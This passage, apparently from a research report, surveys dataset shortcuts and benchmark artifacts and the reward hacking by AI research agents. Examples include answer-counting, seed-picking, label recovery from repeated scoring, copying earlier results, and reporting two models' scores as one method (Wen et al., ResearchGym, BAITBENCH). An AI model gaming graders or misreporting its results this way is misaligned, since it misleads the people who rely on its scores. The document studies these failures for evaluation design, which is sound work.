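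A shortcut can also depend on both sentences, and then hiding one of them won't reveal it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models were assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would imply "The doctor paid the actor". The rule usually works in the MultiNLI training data, where they counted 2,158 examples that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it.

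They built a test set, HANS, in which this rule and two narrower versions of it are wrong half the time. Four models with high scores on MultiNLI almost always answered "entailment". On the examples where that answer was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. A score so far below chance is more informative than a score at chance because it shows that the models were consistently applying the wrong rule.

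BERT scored 0% on examples that only swapped the subject and object, even though other work had shown that it could tell them apart. Training on examples like those in HANS made the failures less severe. This suggests that the failures came at least partly from the original training data, which did little to train BERT to use the grammatical distinctions it could already make.

### Is every simple correlation suspect?

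These studies identified suspicious words by judging whether each one ought to matter. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) instead argues for a general rule that no single feature in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label. With two labels, each label should have a probability of 0.5 given the presence of any particular word.

They apply this even to words that seem legitimate. A film review containing "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but the word can also appear in "I expected something amazing and left after an hour". A competent reader wouldn't judge the review by that word alone. A model that does so has learned how often the word appears in positive reviews, which is different from understanding them.

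Gardner and colleagues also show why such correlations are common. Suppose "amazing" is equally likely to appear in positive and negative reviews, but the person collecting the data finds it odd in negative ones and rejects a fraction r of the negative reviews that contain it. For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of reviews with the word that are positive is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.2, the share is 0.56.

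Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to 0.5. With 100 reviews containing "amazing", a share of 0.56 is about one standard error from 0.5 and could easily be chance. With 10,000, it is 11 standard errors away. A model trained on the larger dataset also has more evidence for the shortcut.

Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words in SNLI and found many more artifacts than earlier studies had, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". Models had learned these correlations. Given one word and no other text, an SNLI model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability if the word was strongly correlated with that label than if it wasn't.

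The main objection to this rule is that it flags almost every word. Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that nearly every word in realistic language will be correlated with the label to some extent, so a statistical test can't pick out the harmful correlations. That requires knowledge of the subject. He also shows that a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. For example, if half the reviews containing "not" deny something good and half deny something bad, "not" doesn't predict the label by itself, but deleting it would reverse the meaning of each review.

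*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that some features that look like artifacts, such as negation words, help determine the right answer, so even an ideal reader would depend on them. A model that ignored "not" would be worse at reading. According to *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), removing every such correlation from a dataset would throw away meaningful information.

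The disagreement is partly about what a score is used for. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is useful for sorting reviews, but it is a problem for someone who wants to claim that a model understands them. A research agent's task usually involves a similar claim, because a person wants to know whether a new method works. A strong correlation between a cue and the label therefore seems best treated as a reason to run a baseline that uses only the cue, not as proof that the dataset is worthless.

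### Shortcuts in tests of language models

Many benchmarks, including some safety tests, still contain shortcuts. The problem remains even though modern language models can answer questions without any training on the benchmark.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses 817 questions to test whether language models repeat common falsehoods. In one multiple-choice version, each question has one correct option and four or five incorrect ones, so guessing would get about one in five right. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), by Alex Turner under the name TurnTrout, showed that someone could in theory use simple rules to get 79.6% right without seeing the questions.

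One rule is to eliminate any option that implies another. If the options include both "Jesus turned water into wine" and "Water can be turned into wine", the first can't be the single correct answer, because the second would also be correct. The other rule is to choose the odd one out. When Turner had a language model apply these rules, it got about two thirds right, so the full theoretical score was hard to reach in practice.

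*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) explains how the flaw arose. The benchmark's creators wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another to help grade free-form responses, then reused them as multiple-choice options. In the original scoring method, a model rated each option separately and couldn't compare them. Later users showed models all the options together, which made the shortcut available.

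The revised version has one correct and one incorrect option for each question, and the two are similar in length and format where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, and Evans and colleagues infer that models hadn't been benefiting much from the extra options. This is weak evidence, because guessing gets 50% with two options and about 20% with five, so a model could have gained from the shortcut and still scored lower on the old version.

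The revision removed the odd-one-out rule but not every shortcut. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the revised answers, including their length, how much they hedge and whether they open with a negation. The classifier was right 68.9% of the time without the questions, according to the paper's project page. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

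The same six features did even better on HaluEval QA, a test for made-up claims, with an AUROC of 0.973. They also still worked on SNLI and MultiNLI, eight years after researchers had exposed the artifacts in those datasets.

To check whether models trained on TruthfulQA learn these cues, Namjoo and colleagues also built a test in which the false answers hedge and open with negations while the true ones are blunt. A classifier based on the language model Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% right after training on the original TruthfulQA, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and 45.0% after training on a cleaned version. This matters particularly for alignment research, because a lie detector trained on such data may instead detect cautious phrasing.

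Automatic chat comparisons have no fixed answers, so a language model judges which of two responses is better, and this judge can be fooled. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same response to every request. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for the advantage of longer responses, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

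This strategy is trivial because it ignores the request. But an ordinary constant answer wouldn't have done so well. The researchers had to design the text to mislead the judge, so the exploit is partly an attack on the judge. Balanced accuracy can't rule out the exploit, because these comparisons have no fixed labels.

### Recent audits

Audits from the past 18 months or so suggest that models can often answer current benchmark items from partial input too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. The ranking of several models changed when they had to write their own answers. *BenchMarker* (2026) turns this kind of check into a tool. Three strong models try each item from the options alone, and their majority vote decides whether the item has a shortcut.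 A correct answer isn't enough to flag an item, because the flag also depends on how the models reached it. This distinction matters because, given the full item, models score much higher on items they can also answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on items with shortcuts.

Image benchmarks have the same problem. *MMGist* (2026) removed the images from two widely used benchmarks, and models still scored 66.7% on AI2D, which covers scientific diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. *ASTERISM* (2026) examined 32,688 items from 19 benchmarks, most of which were built to test reasoning across several images. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the items, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%.

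These figures combine answers that exploit artifacts in a benchmark with answers that come from general knowledge. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) separates the two by training a model on the text of some test items, without the images, and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, which was built from templates, training raised the model's score by 17.9 points, so the text contained patterns specific to that benchmark. On MMMU, training helped very little, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. A model that answers from general knowledge hasn't necessarily found an artifact. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that some models given only the answer options can work out the missing question, which takes real skill.

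The clearest recent artifacts are in tests of whether a model knows when to abstain. Pairing unanswerable questions with answerable ones prevents a model from scoring well by always answering "I don't know", but *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) shows that the pairing can introduce other shortcuts. In one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, the question text alone separated the two kinds perfectly (AUROC 100%). The designers had made questions unanswerable by removing options or using standard templates, and both changes are easy to detect without the image. In part of another benchmark, the images alone separated the two kinds perfectly, because covering up information had left visible marks.

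### How an agent finds a shortcut

The classifiers in the earlier studies acquired their shortcuts through gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce its errors. Each contradiction containing "nobody" shifts the weights slightly, until the word pushes the network towards that label. The network never describes the pattern or considers whether to use it. People may also struggle to find the pattern afterwards. The pneumonia detector had almost seven million parameters, and Zech and colleagues noticed that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its portable X-rays with inverted colours only when they looked through the images themselves.

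A research agent can find a shortcut by analysing the data, as Gururangan and colleagues did. It can count how often each word occurs with each label, notice that "nobody" predicts one of them, and write a one-line rule. Sometimes it doesn't need labels. For example, Turner's rule about options that imply one another follows from the format of the test. The forum comment *How does an LLM explain it’s unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?* gives a small example of a language model describing a shortcut. While sorting the revised answers, the model named "nuanced" versus "exaggerated" as a helpful distinction, which is a difference in style that a trained classifier would have learned without describing it.

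Once an agent has put a shortcut into words, it can either warn the people who set the task, as an auditor would, or submit the shortcut as its method. The six-feature classifier from *Judging by the Cover* would be a useful audit if the agent reported it as a warning, and a trivial baseline exploit if the agent submitted it as its method.

Unlike gradient descent, an agent may also leave written evidence of its choice. Rogero cites a benchmark of tool-using agents in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. The rationales often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so someone searching the logs for an admission of cheating would miss many of them.

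Agents can still pick up shortcuts unintentionally, because much of their work is training models. An agent that trained BERT on the argument test could report 77% in good faith, without having checked whether the word "not" predicted the answers. An evaluator would have to rerun the model with the claims reversed to discover the problem.

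## The weak-to-strong experiment: choosing the most common answer

Agents submitted shortcuts of this kind in an April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. On chat response data, the agents did far better than two human researchers. On mathematics and coding data, agents also found ways to score well that bypassed the weak model.

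### Weak-to-strong supervision

Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate responses, which works only while people can tell good responses from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, its human supervisors may be unable to judge whether the code is safe to run. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to study this problem with existing models, using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the future model.

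The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher, and it still makes many mistakes.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, and train the large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The student could learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. But a large model has usually learned a lot about the task already, so it may need the labels only to identify which task to do. In that case, it can do better than its teacher.

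Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 85%. A student with 70% accuracy has recovered 10 of the 25 points, so its PGR is 0.4. A student as accurate as its teacher gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score. Later studies, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), use the same formula.

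When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they also rewarded it for making confident predictions. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, a task close to the one on which Anthropic's agents later did best.

The formula uses only three accuracies, so it does not account for how the student reached its accuracy. In the example, each extra percentage point of student accuracy adds 0.04 to the PGR, whether the gain comes from better use of the teacher's labels or from a quirk of the test data.

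### The models, the data and the agents

Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, as the weak teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion, as the student. There was a large gap between the two, the teacher did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. They built three testbeds, each requiring the model to choose between two labels.

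| Testbed | What the model judges | Training data and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two responses is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME |
| Coding | Whether a program is correct | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

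The researchers tried hard to prevent shortcuts. They made sure a model couldn't solve the tasks just by relying on memorized pre-training data. In the coding data, they also balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level, so a model couldn't score well by labeling programs for easy problems correct and programs for hard ones incorrect. Most existing methods had a PGR of only about 0.2 on these testbeds.

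Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same data, each starting from a short, vague research direction such as "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out what a model already knows without giving it labels. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

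The agents' methods on the chat data include real attempts at the problem. One trained only on the half of the examples whose teacher labels best fitted patterns in the strong model's internal representations, and had a PGR of 0.75. Another estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example and adjusted the labels accordingly, and had a PGR of 0.78. Both use the strong model's own knowledge to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust, which is what the task was meant to encourage.

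The comparison with the two researchers is less informative than it looks. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That seems quite possible, though the study didn't test it. But this objection only concerns whether agents are better researchers than people. The 0.97 method could work just as well even if a person could also have found it.

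### Counting answers

On the mathematics testbed, a model has to decide whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. The student is supposed to learn this from the teacher's imperfect labels and its own knowledge of mathematics. The agents noticed that the most frequent answer to each problem was often the correct one. That pattern is useful only if the data contain several solutions to the same problem, and it leads to a simple procedure:

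1. Collect all the solutions to one problem.
2. Read the final answer of each solution and ignore the working.
3. Find the answer that occurs most often.
4. Label a solution "correct" if it ends in that answer, and "incorrect" if it doesn't.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's own summary of the study, reports that the agent "skipped the teacher entirely" and told the strong model to always choose the most common answer. The strong model no longer had to judge any mathematics.

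The procedure works because correct solutions all arrive at the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Suppose a problem has ten solutions. Four end in 12, the correct answer, and the others end in 8, 10, 14, 14, 16 and 24. Most are wrong, but 12 is still the most common answer, so the rule labels all ten correctly.

The rule does badly when many solutions contain the same mistake. If the correct answer is 12, but five of ten solutions end in 14, three in 12 and two in other numbers, the rule accepts the five that end in 14 and rejects the three correct ones. It labels only the other two correctly, so its accuracy on that problem is 20%.

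Suppose the most common answer is right on 75% of the problems, and the rule labels every solution to those problems correctly. On the remaining problems, suppose it labels 28% of the solutions correctly. If every problem has the same number of solutions, the rule's overall accuracy is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.82. With the same teacher and ceiling as before, the PGR is (82 − 60)/(85 − 60) = 0.88. The table compares this with other strategies, again using invented numbers and assuming that half of all the solutions are correct.

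| Strategy | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Give every solution the same label | 50% | −0.40 |
| Copy the weak teacher | 60% | 0 |
| Use the teacher's labels in a modestly successful new method | 66% | 0.24 |
| Choose the most common answer | 82% | 0.88 |
| Train the strong model on correct labels | 85% | 1 |

PGR protects against a constant answer, which scores below zero here. But the most-common-answer rule scores more than three times as high as the honest method, so an agent that keeps whatever scores best would drop the honest method. Under this rule, the strong model learns nothing from the weak teacher, and scrambling the teacher's labels would leave the score of 0.88 unchanged. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that the strong model had learned nearly as much from the weak teacher as from correct labels.

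Balancing the labels can make this shortcut stronger. If each problem comes with five right solutions and five wrong ones, no wrong answer can be more common than the right one, and a tie occurs only if all five wrong solutions agree. Choosing the most common answer would then be almost perfectly accurate.

Wen and colleagues object to shortcuts like this one because they use neither the teacher nor the strong model's hidden abilities. Ignoring the teacher's labels would not by itself make this an exploit, since they allow methods that draw on the strong model's own knowledge instead. One of their baselines just prompts the strong model with a carefully written question. Majority voting can be a legitimate method in other settings, but here it doesn't help with the problem of supervising a more capable model. It needs many attempts at the same problem and a short final answer to compare,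 which a person trying to judge a single huge program doesn't have.

### Two shortcuts in the coding data

Agents sorted the programs in the coding testbed by which language model had written them. An invented example shows why balancing the labels at each level of difficulty didn't prevent this.

| Programs | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, easy problems | 80 | 20 |
| Model B, easy problems | 20 | 80 |
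| Model A, hard problems | 70 | 30 |
| Model B, hard problems | 30 | 70 |

Half of the programs are correct for easy and hard problems alike, so knowing the difficulty doesn't help. But a rule that accepts everything by model A and rejects everything by model B is right on 300 of the 400 programs, or 75%. With the 60% teacher and the 85% ceiling from before, that would be a PGR of 0.6. Applying the rule takes only clues about which model wrote a program, such as its variable names or comment layout, and no understanding of what the program does.

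An agent also has to find out which group is better, and Wen and colleagues don't explain how their agent did this. An agent could submit the rule once and see whether the score is high or low, or it could use the teacher's labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on correct and incorrect programs alike, it will label 55% of model A's programs as correct and 45% of model B's. Over several hundred programs, that difference would usually be enough to show which model is better. A shortcut can therefore use the teacher's labels, but only for one fact about each group.

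In the other coding shortcut, agents wrote unit tests, ran the programs and labelled each one according to the result. This takes more work than counting answers, but it is a sensible way to check whether a program is correct, because one that passes well-chosen tests probably works. However, the testbed was a stand-in for situations in which the supervisor has no such check, and the method bypasses both the teacher and the student.

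Running the programs could also produce a PGR above 1. If the tests give the right label for 95% of programs, the PGR in the running example is (95 − 60)/(85 − 60) = 1.4. An evaluator should be suspicious of such a score, since it means the method did better than training the strong model on correct labels. A score of 0.6 or 0.88 would not raise the same suspicion, because a good weak-to-strong method could also reach it.

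### Gains from repeated scoring

Some of the agents' other exploits relied on the scoring service accepting unlimited submissions. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. It kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

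Picking the best seed raises the score even if the method hasn't improved. Suppose a student's accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 20 seeds will be about 1.9 points above the average, which adds about 0.07 to the PGR when the gap is 25 points. That is small next to the 0.88 in the mathematics example, but nearly a third of the honest method's 0.24. Using the winning model to train the next generation gives the agent another chance to select on the test score.

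Other research agents do something similar. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from Arcadia Impact, describes an agent that decided its hidden metric was mostly noise. It then made more than ten almost identical submissions in a row to try to get a lucky score.

Wen and colleagues' agents also recovered some of the test labels from the scores they received.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions stopped these exploits only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same hacks. A limit would do even less against the most-common-answer rule, because an agent can write that rule after looking at the data and submit it once.

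Burns and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem in 2023. They checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, so they held out about half of their language tasks, and GPT-4, from this process. The held-out tasks could have revealed whether they had accidentally tuned a method to the other tasks.

None of the researchers in the Anthropic study had predicted the agents' hacks. When they found one, they patched the environment, and the agents came up with others. Li and colleagues have since included a task based on this environment among the 13 tasks they use to collect examples of reward hacking.

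### Why the out-of-distribution tests missed the shortcuts

Each testbed had an out-of-distribution test, the usual way to catch a shortcut. But Wen and colleagues report that in both mathematics and coding, high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on these tests.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers changed the problems but not the way they turned them into test items. Problems from the AIME, an American school competition, differ from those in the training data, but an agent can still count the answers if the testbed includes several solutions to each problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so they are easy to compare, and two unrelated mistakes will seldom give the same one. An agent can also run programs for hard problems as well as easy ones, and if the same language models wrote both sets, it can recognise their styles in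 both.

The pneumonia detector did worse in Indiana because its shortcut didn't work on X-rays from a new source. *BAITBENCH* (2026) sets up a similar failure on purpose by planting a shortcut in each machine-learning task that raises the public test score but makes performance collapse on a held-out split. The gap between the two scores shows whether an agent used the shortcut. But designing such a split requires knowing the shortcut in advance, and Wen and colleagues didn't know the one in their experiment.

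An out-of-distribution test may even favour the shortcut over a legitimate method if the evaluator looks for the smallest drop in performance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested ordinary weak-to-strong training on images with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of them, the student did worse than its weak teacher. A legitimate method can therefore lose all of its advantage on unfamiliar data, while the most-common-answer rule keeps working as long as correct solutions agree and incorrect ones don't.

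The agents never saw the labels for the out-of-distribution data, but the service scored their methods on both test sets, so they could discard any method that did badly on either. Wen and colleagues accept that this made their test set, in effect, a validation set. A shortcut that worked only on the in-distribution data would have scored poorly on the other set, giving the agents a reason to look for one that worked on both.

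### What the 0.97 result rests on

Wen and colleagues used the chat data for the main runs because it had been harder to hack. Each chat item requires choosing the better of two responses, so there is usually no final answer to count and no program to run. The 0.97 therefore didn't come from the shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data. But choosing lucky seeds works on any data, so some of the 0.97 may be luck. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified hacked entries.

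The researchers got stronger evidence when they applied two of the chat methods to the other testbeds. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the method itself, so nobody could add a step that counted answers or ran programs.

| Method | Chat data | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | Not the best | 0.75 | Made performance worse |
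| Best result of the two researchers | 0.23 | Not part of the seven-day comparison | Not part of the seven-day comparison |

The coding score of 0.47 was still about double that of the best human-tuned method. Wen and colleagues think the second method failed on coding because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

Nobody could tell from the score alone whether the 0.94 on mathematics came from a successful answer-counting exploit. The result is more credible because the agents had developed the method on data with no answers to count, and the researchers then kept it fixed. If the agents had spent their 800 hours on the mathematics data instead, the same score would have been much weaker evidence of progress on weak-to-strong supervision.

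The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The study identifies it as the method that estimated the teacher's mistakes, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. In production, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This trial is weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97, because that was a different method. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless contrasts this failure with the 0.97 and describes the results as vanishing in production. Anthropic's summary likewise calls the tested idea the agents' most effective method.

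The experiment also tested its method only narrowly. The method corrects the teacher's labels using how strongly the untrained model prefers one response to another. The researchers measured this only by asking the model for a one-letter choice between A and B, and the preferences were too weak to be useful. They suspect that a better way of asking, such as letting the model reason first, might have worked.

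Wen and colleagues still take the result as a sign that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. The method tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did use a weak teacher and a strong model, and it failed when the strong model's preferences were too faint to help. The mathematics exploit has a different weakness, because choosing the most common answer would have scored just as high with any teacher and any student.

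## Trivial solutions in other research tasks, and how often agents submit them

Counting answers worked because of how Wen and colleagues built one testbed. To see whether other research tasks have similar weaknesses, Li and colleagues audited the graders of 12 tasks, five from the ResearchGym benchmark and seven from the AutoLab benchmark. They list an exploit for every task, and several require none of the intended work.

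### Graders that reward doing nothing

In the continual-learning task, an agent has to teach an image classifier new classes a few at a time without making it forget the earlier ones. Forgetting happens because training on new classes changes the weights used for the old ones. The exploit avoids this by taking a network that already turns images into useful lists of numbers and keeping its weights fixed. It stores the average list for each class, then gives a new image the label of the class whose average is nearest to the image's own list.

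One of the task's two metrics is a running average of accuracy on all the classes seen so far. A frozen network does well on it because nothing in the network changes, so the metric can't distinguish freezing the network from preventing forgetting as it learns. Li and colleagues put the frozen network's scores at about 86% for final accuracy and 91% for the running average, level with the published method InfLoRA.

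Another task is to find a better way for simulated robots to learn from past experience. One of the robots, a one-legged hopper, earns points for moving forward, plus one point for every time step it stays upright. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a hopper that stands still earns about 1,000 points. If it tries to move, it may fall and miss the remaining points, so small changes to its behaviour tend to lower the score.

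Both tasks come from *ResearchGym*, for which Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took the code of recent conference papers, removed each paper's own method, and asked agents to beat the remaining baselines. Their results on each task's main test show how the trivial strategies compare with real attempts.

| | Continual learning, final accuracy | Continual learning, running average | Robot learning, average return |
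|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial strategy | about 86% | about 91% | about 1,000 |
| GPT-5 agent, average of three runs | 30.8% | 43.2% | 580 |
| GPT-5 agent, best of three runs | 80.4% | 86.0% | 1,407 |
| Strongest baseline supplied | 86.8% | 91.7% | 3,395 |
| The paper's own method | 88.0% | 92.5% | 4,102 |

On the continual learning task, the frozen network would have beaten all three of the GPT-5 agent's runs. It would also reach about 98% of the score of the paper's own method, while Claude Code reached 98.5% and Codex 97.9%, so their scores alone can't show whether their methods did anything useful.

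The agents seem to have made real attempts at this task. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs, and every method added small trainable parts to the network and penalised changes to important weights. But a strong enough penalty leaves the network almost frozen, so an agent that tuned the penalty to raise its score could end up close to the trivial strategy without intending to.

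Standing still is a weaker exploit because it earns less than a third of the baseline's return, which anyone comparing the two would notice. But an agent that keeps every solution that beats its own previous score might still keep this one.

In the retrieval task, an agent must adapt a model that matches images with captions so that it handles test queries unlike its training data. An agent can exploit this by submitting the original model as the "adapted" one, for example by setting the learning rate to zero. According to Li and colleagues, the unchanged model already beats the published baselines, because the score mostly reflects how good the original model was. An agent could raise the average score further by running only the easier kinds of altered query.

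In the video task mentioned earlier, a model is given ten frames of moving digits and predicts the next ten, and the metrics are based on squared error. Suppose a digit covers 100 white pixels on a black background, and the model draws it perfectly but slightly to one side, so that only 40 pixels overlap. It misses 60 white pixels and paints 60 black ones white, for a total squared error of 120. An all-black frame has an error of 100. The black frame has the lower error whenever less than half of the digit overlaps, even though it contains no information about how the digits move.

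A text-recognition task has a similar problem. Its metric, character error rate, is the number of corrections needed divided by the length of the true text. A model that outputs nothing needs one insertion per character, so it scores 1. A model that produces a lot of wrong text can score 1.5 or 3.0, so training it to output nothing would appear to improve it.

For visual mathematics problems, the grader looks for the model's final answer and, if it can't find one, takes the last number in the text. A model that always writes "4" therefore makes a valid attempt at every problem and is right whenever the answer is 4. A separate check is meant to confirm that training hasn't damaged the model's general abilities, but it only searches for the correct answer somewhere in the output, so a model could pass by listing every likely answer.

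A trivial strategy can also be a useful baseline. In one AutoLab task, an agent chooses up to 5,000 training examples to improve how well a model follows instructions. There is no minimum, so it can choose a handful and leave the model almost unchanged. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reproduces an agent's notes from a similar task, in which the untrained model followed 47.3% of the test prompts. The agent trained the model on eight examples, enough for a single update of the weights, and matched that score. It concluded that the fixed training recipe harmed the model whichever examples it chose.

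The same agent had earlier seen a score of 52% on a 50-prompt test, an apparent gain of five points. The standard error was seven points, so this was weak evidence of improvement, and the gain disappeared on the full test of 541 prompts.

### What the agents did

Li and colleagues mark only one of these 12 exploits as used by an agent, which saved a model called ZeroPredictor in the video task. The other 11 are weaknesses the auditors found in the graders.

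The 169 hacked runs in their collection don't show how common this behaviour is either. Only 41 contain hacks that agents came up with during their work. For the other 128, the researchers had a language model insert hacking commands into records of real runs, because natural hacks were too rare and too similar. Agents seldom hacked when their instructions prohibited it, and when they did, they mostly invented results or picked favourable random seeds. The researchers may have missed some natural hacks, since they used an AI model to find candidates and even their best monitor located hacks imperfectly.

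Garikaparthi and colleagues describe two clear cases of cheating in more than 35 runs, both by Claude Code. In one, the agent couldn't generate the data it needed, so it searched the disk and copied files that earlier agents had computed. In the other, it ran two versions of a retrieval model. The first found the right caption for 79.0% of images but the right image for only 0.1% of captions. The second found the right image for 79.3% of captions but the right caption for only 0.1% of images. The agent reported the two high scores as the results of a single method.

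*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the model calls and committed code from two case studies and found no sign that agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Seven of 11 respondents had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick. The study covers only two cases, and the agents were writing papers rather than trying to raise a single number, which may have given them less incentive to cheat.

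In Chen and colleagues' study, where agents did have scores to raise, about 2% of submitted methods were confirmed as cheating. The rate could be much higher on a task with an easy shortcut.

### Three tasks with a planted shortcut

*BAITBENCH* measures how often agents take a shortcut when one is available. Its three tasks use synthetic tables, with 50 numerical features in each row and a target to predict. An agent gets training data and a public test set but never sees the held-out set.

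In the entity-overlap task, rows come in groups of five from the same source, such as a user or a device. The features explain 40% of the variance in the target, an offset specific to each source explains another 40%, and the rest is noise. Four rows from each source are in the training data and the fifth is in the public test. An honest model uses only the features, which don't predict the offset, so it leaves at least 60% of the variance unexplained. A program that ignores the features and averages the source's four training targets leaves only about 25% unexplained, with 20% from noise in the test row and 5% from noise in the average. The held-out rows all come from new sources, so the program has no training targets to average for them.

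In the near-duplicate task, the rows have no identifiers, but each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target. Copying the target of the nearest training row gives an error of zero, while a model that had learned the real relationship would have a typical error of about 0.8. The copies are easy to find because they are about 0.15 apart, while unrelated rows are about 10 apart. The held-out set has no such copies.

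In the no-signal task, the features are random and a coin flip decides each label. No method can be more than 50% accurate on new data, except by luck.

Each agent worked in a loop modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch, in which a read-only evaluator scored the agent's program on the public test set. One prompt contained only the instruction to get the best score, and the other added a rule against relying on shortcuts. Each of the seven agents had 180 runs, ten for every combination of three tasks, three dataset sizes and two prompts. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then examined the records of each run and decided whether the submitted solution was a reward hack.

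Averaged over both judges, 57.1% of runs were reward hacks. The table breaks this down by agent and task.

| Agent | Entity overlap | Near-duplicates | No signal | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 30.8% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.8% | 95.0% | 17.5% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 91.7% | 23.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 86.7% | 16.7% | 62.2% |
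| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.7% | 70.0% | 9.2% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 65.8% | 8.3% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.2% | 0% | 8.3% | 20.8% |
| All agents | 82.5% | 72.5% | 16.3% | 57.1% |

Kimi K2.5's low rate mostly reflects how little work it did. More than half of its runs logged no experiments, and among those that logged at least one, the rate was 46.8%. The rule against shortcuts made little difference overall. The rate was 54.0% with the rule and 60.2% without it.

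The rate of reward hacking fell as datasets grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. The researchers suggest that an honest pattern is easier to learn from more data. The entity-overlap task didn't follow this trend, perhaps because looking up the source was still the easiest way to get a good score.

The held-out scores show how much of the public score was real.

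| Tasks and metric | Judges' verdict | Median gap between public and held-out scores | Share that did worse on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap and near-duplicates (typical error) | Reward hack | 1.005 | 100% |
| Entity overlap and near-duplicates (typical error) | Not a hack | 0.012 | 72.4% |
| No signal (accuracy) | Reward hack | 25 points | 96.3% |
| No signal (accuracy) | Not a hack | 0.5 points | 69.4% |

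These gaps can't confirm that the judges were right, because the judges saw the held-out scores before deciding. But the gaps themselves don't depend on anyone's judgement, and a user who relied on the public score in a typical hacked run would have been badly misled.

### When there is nothing to learn

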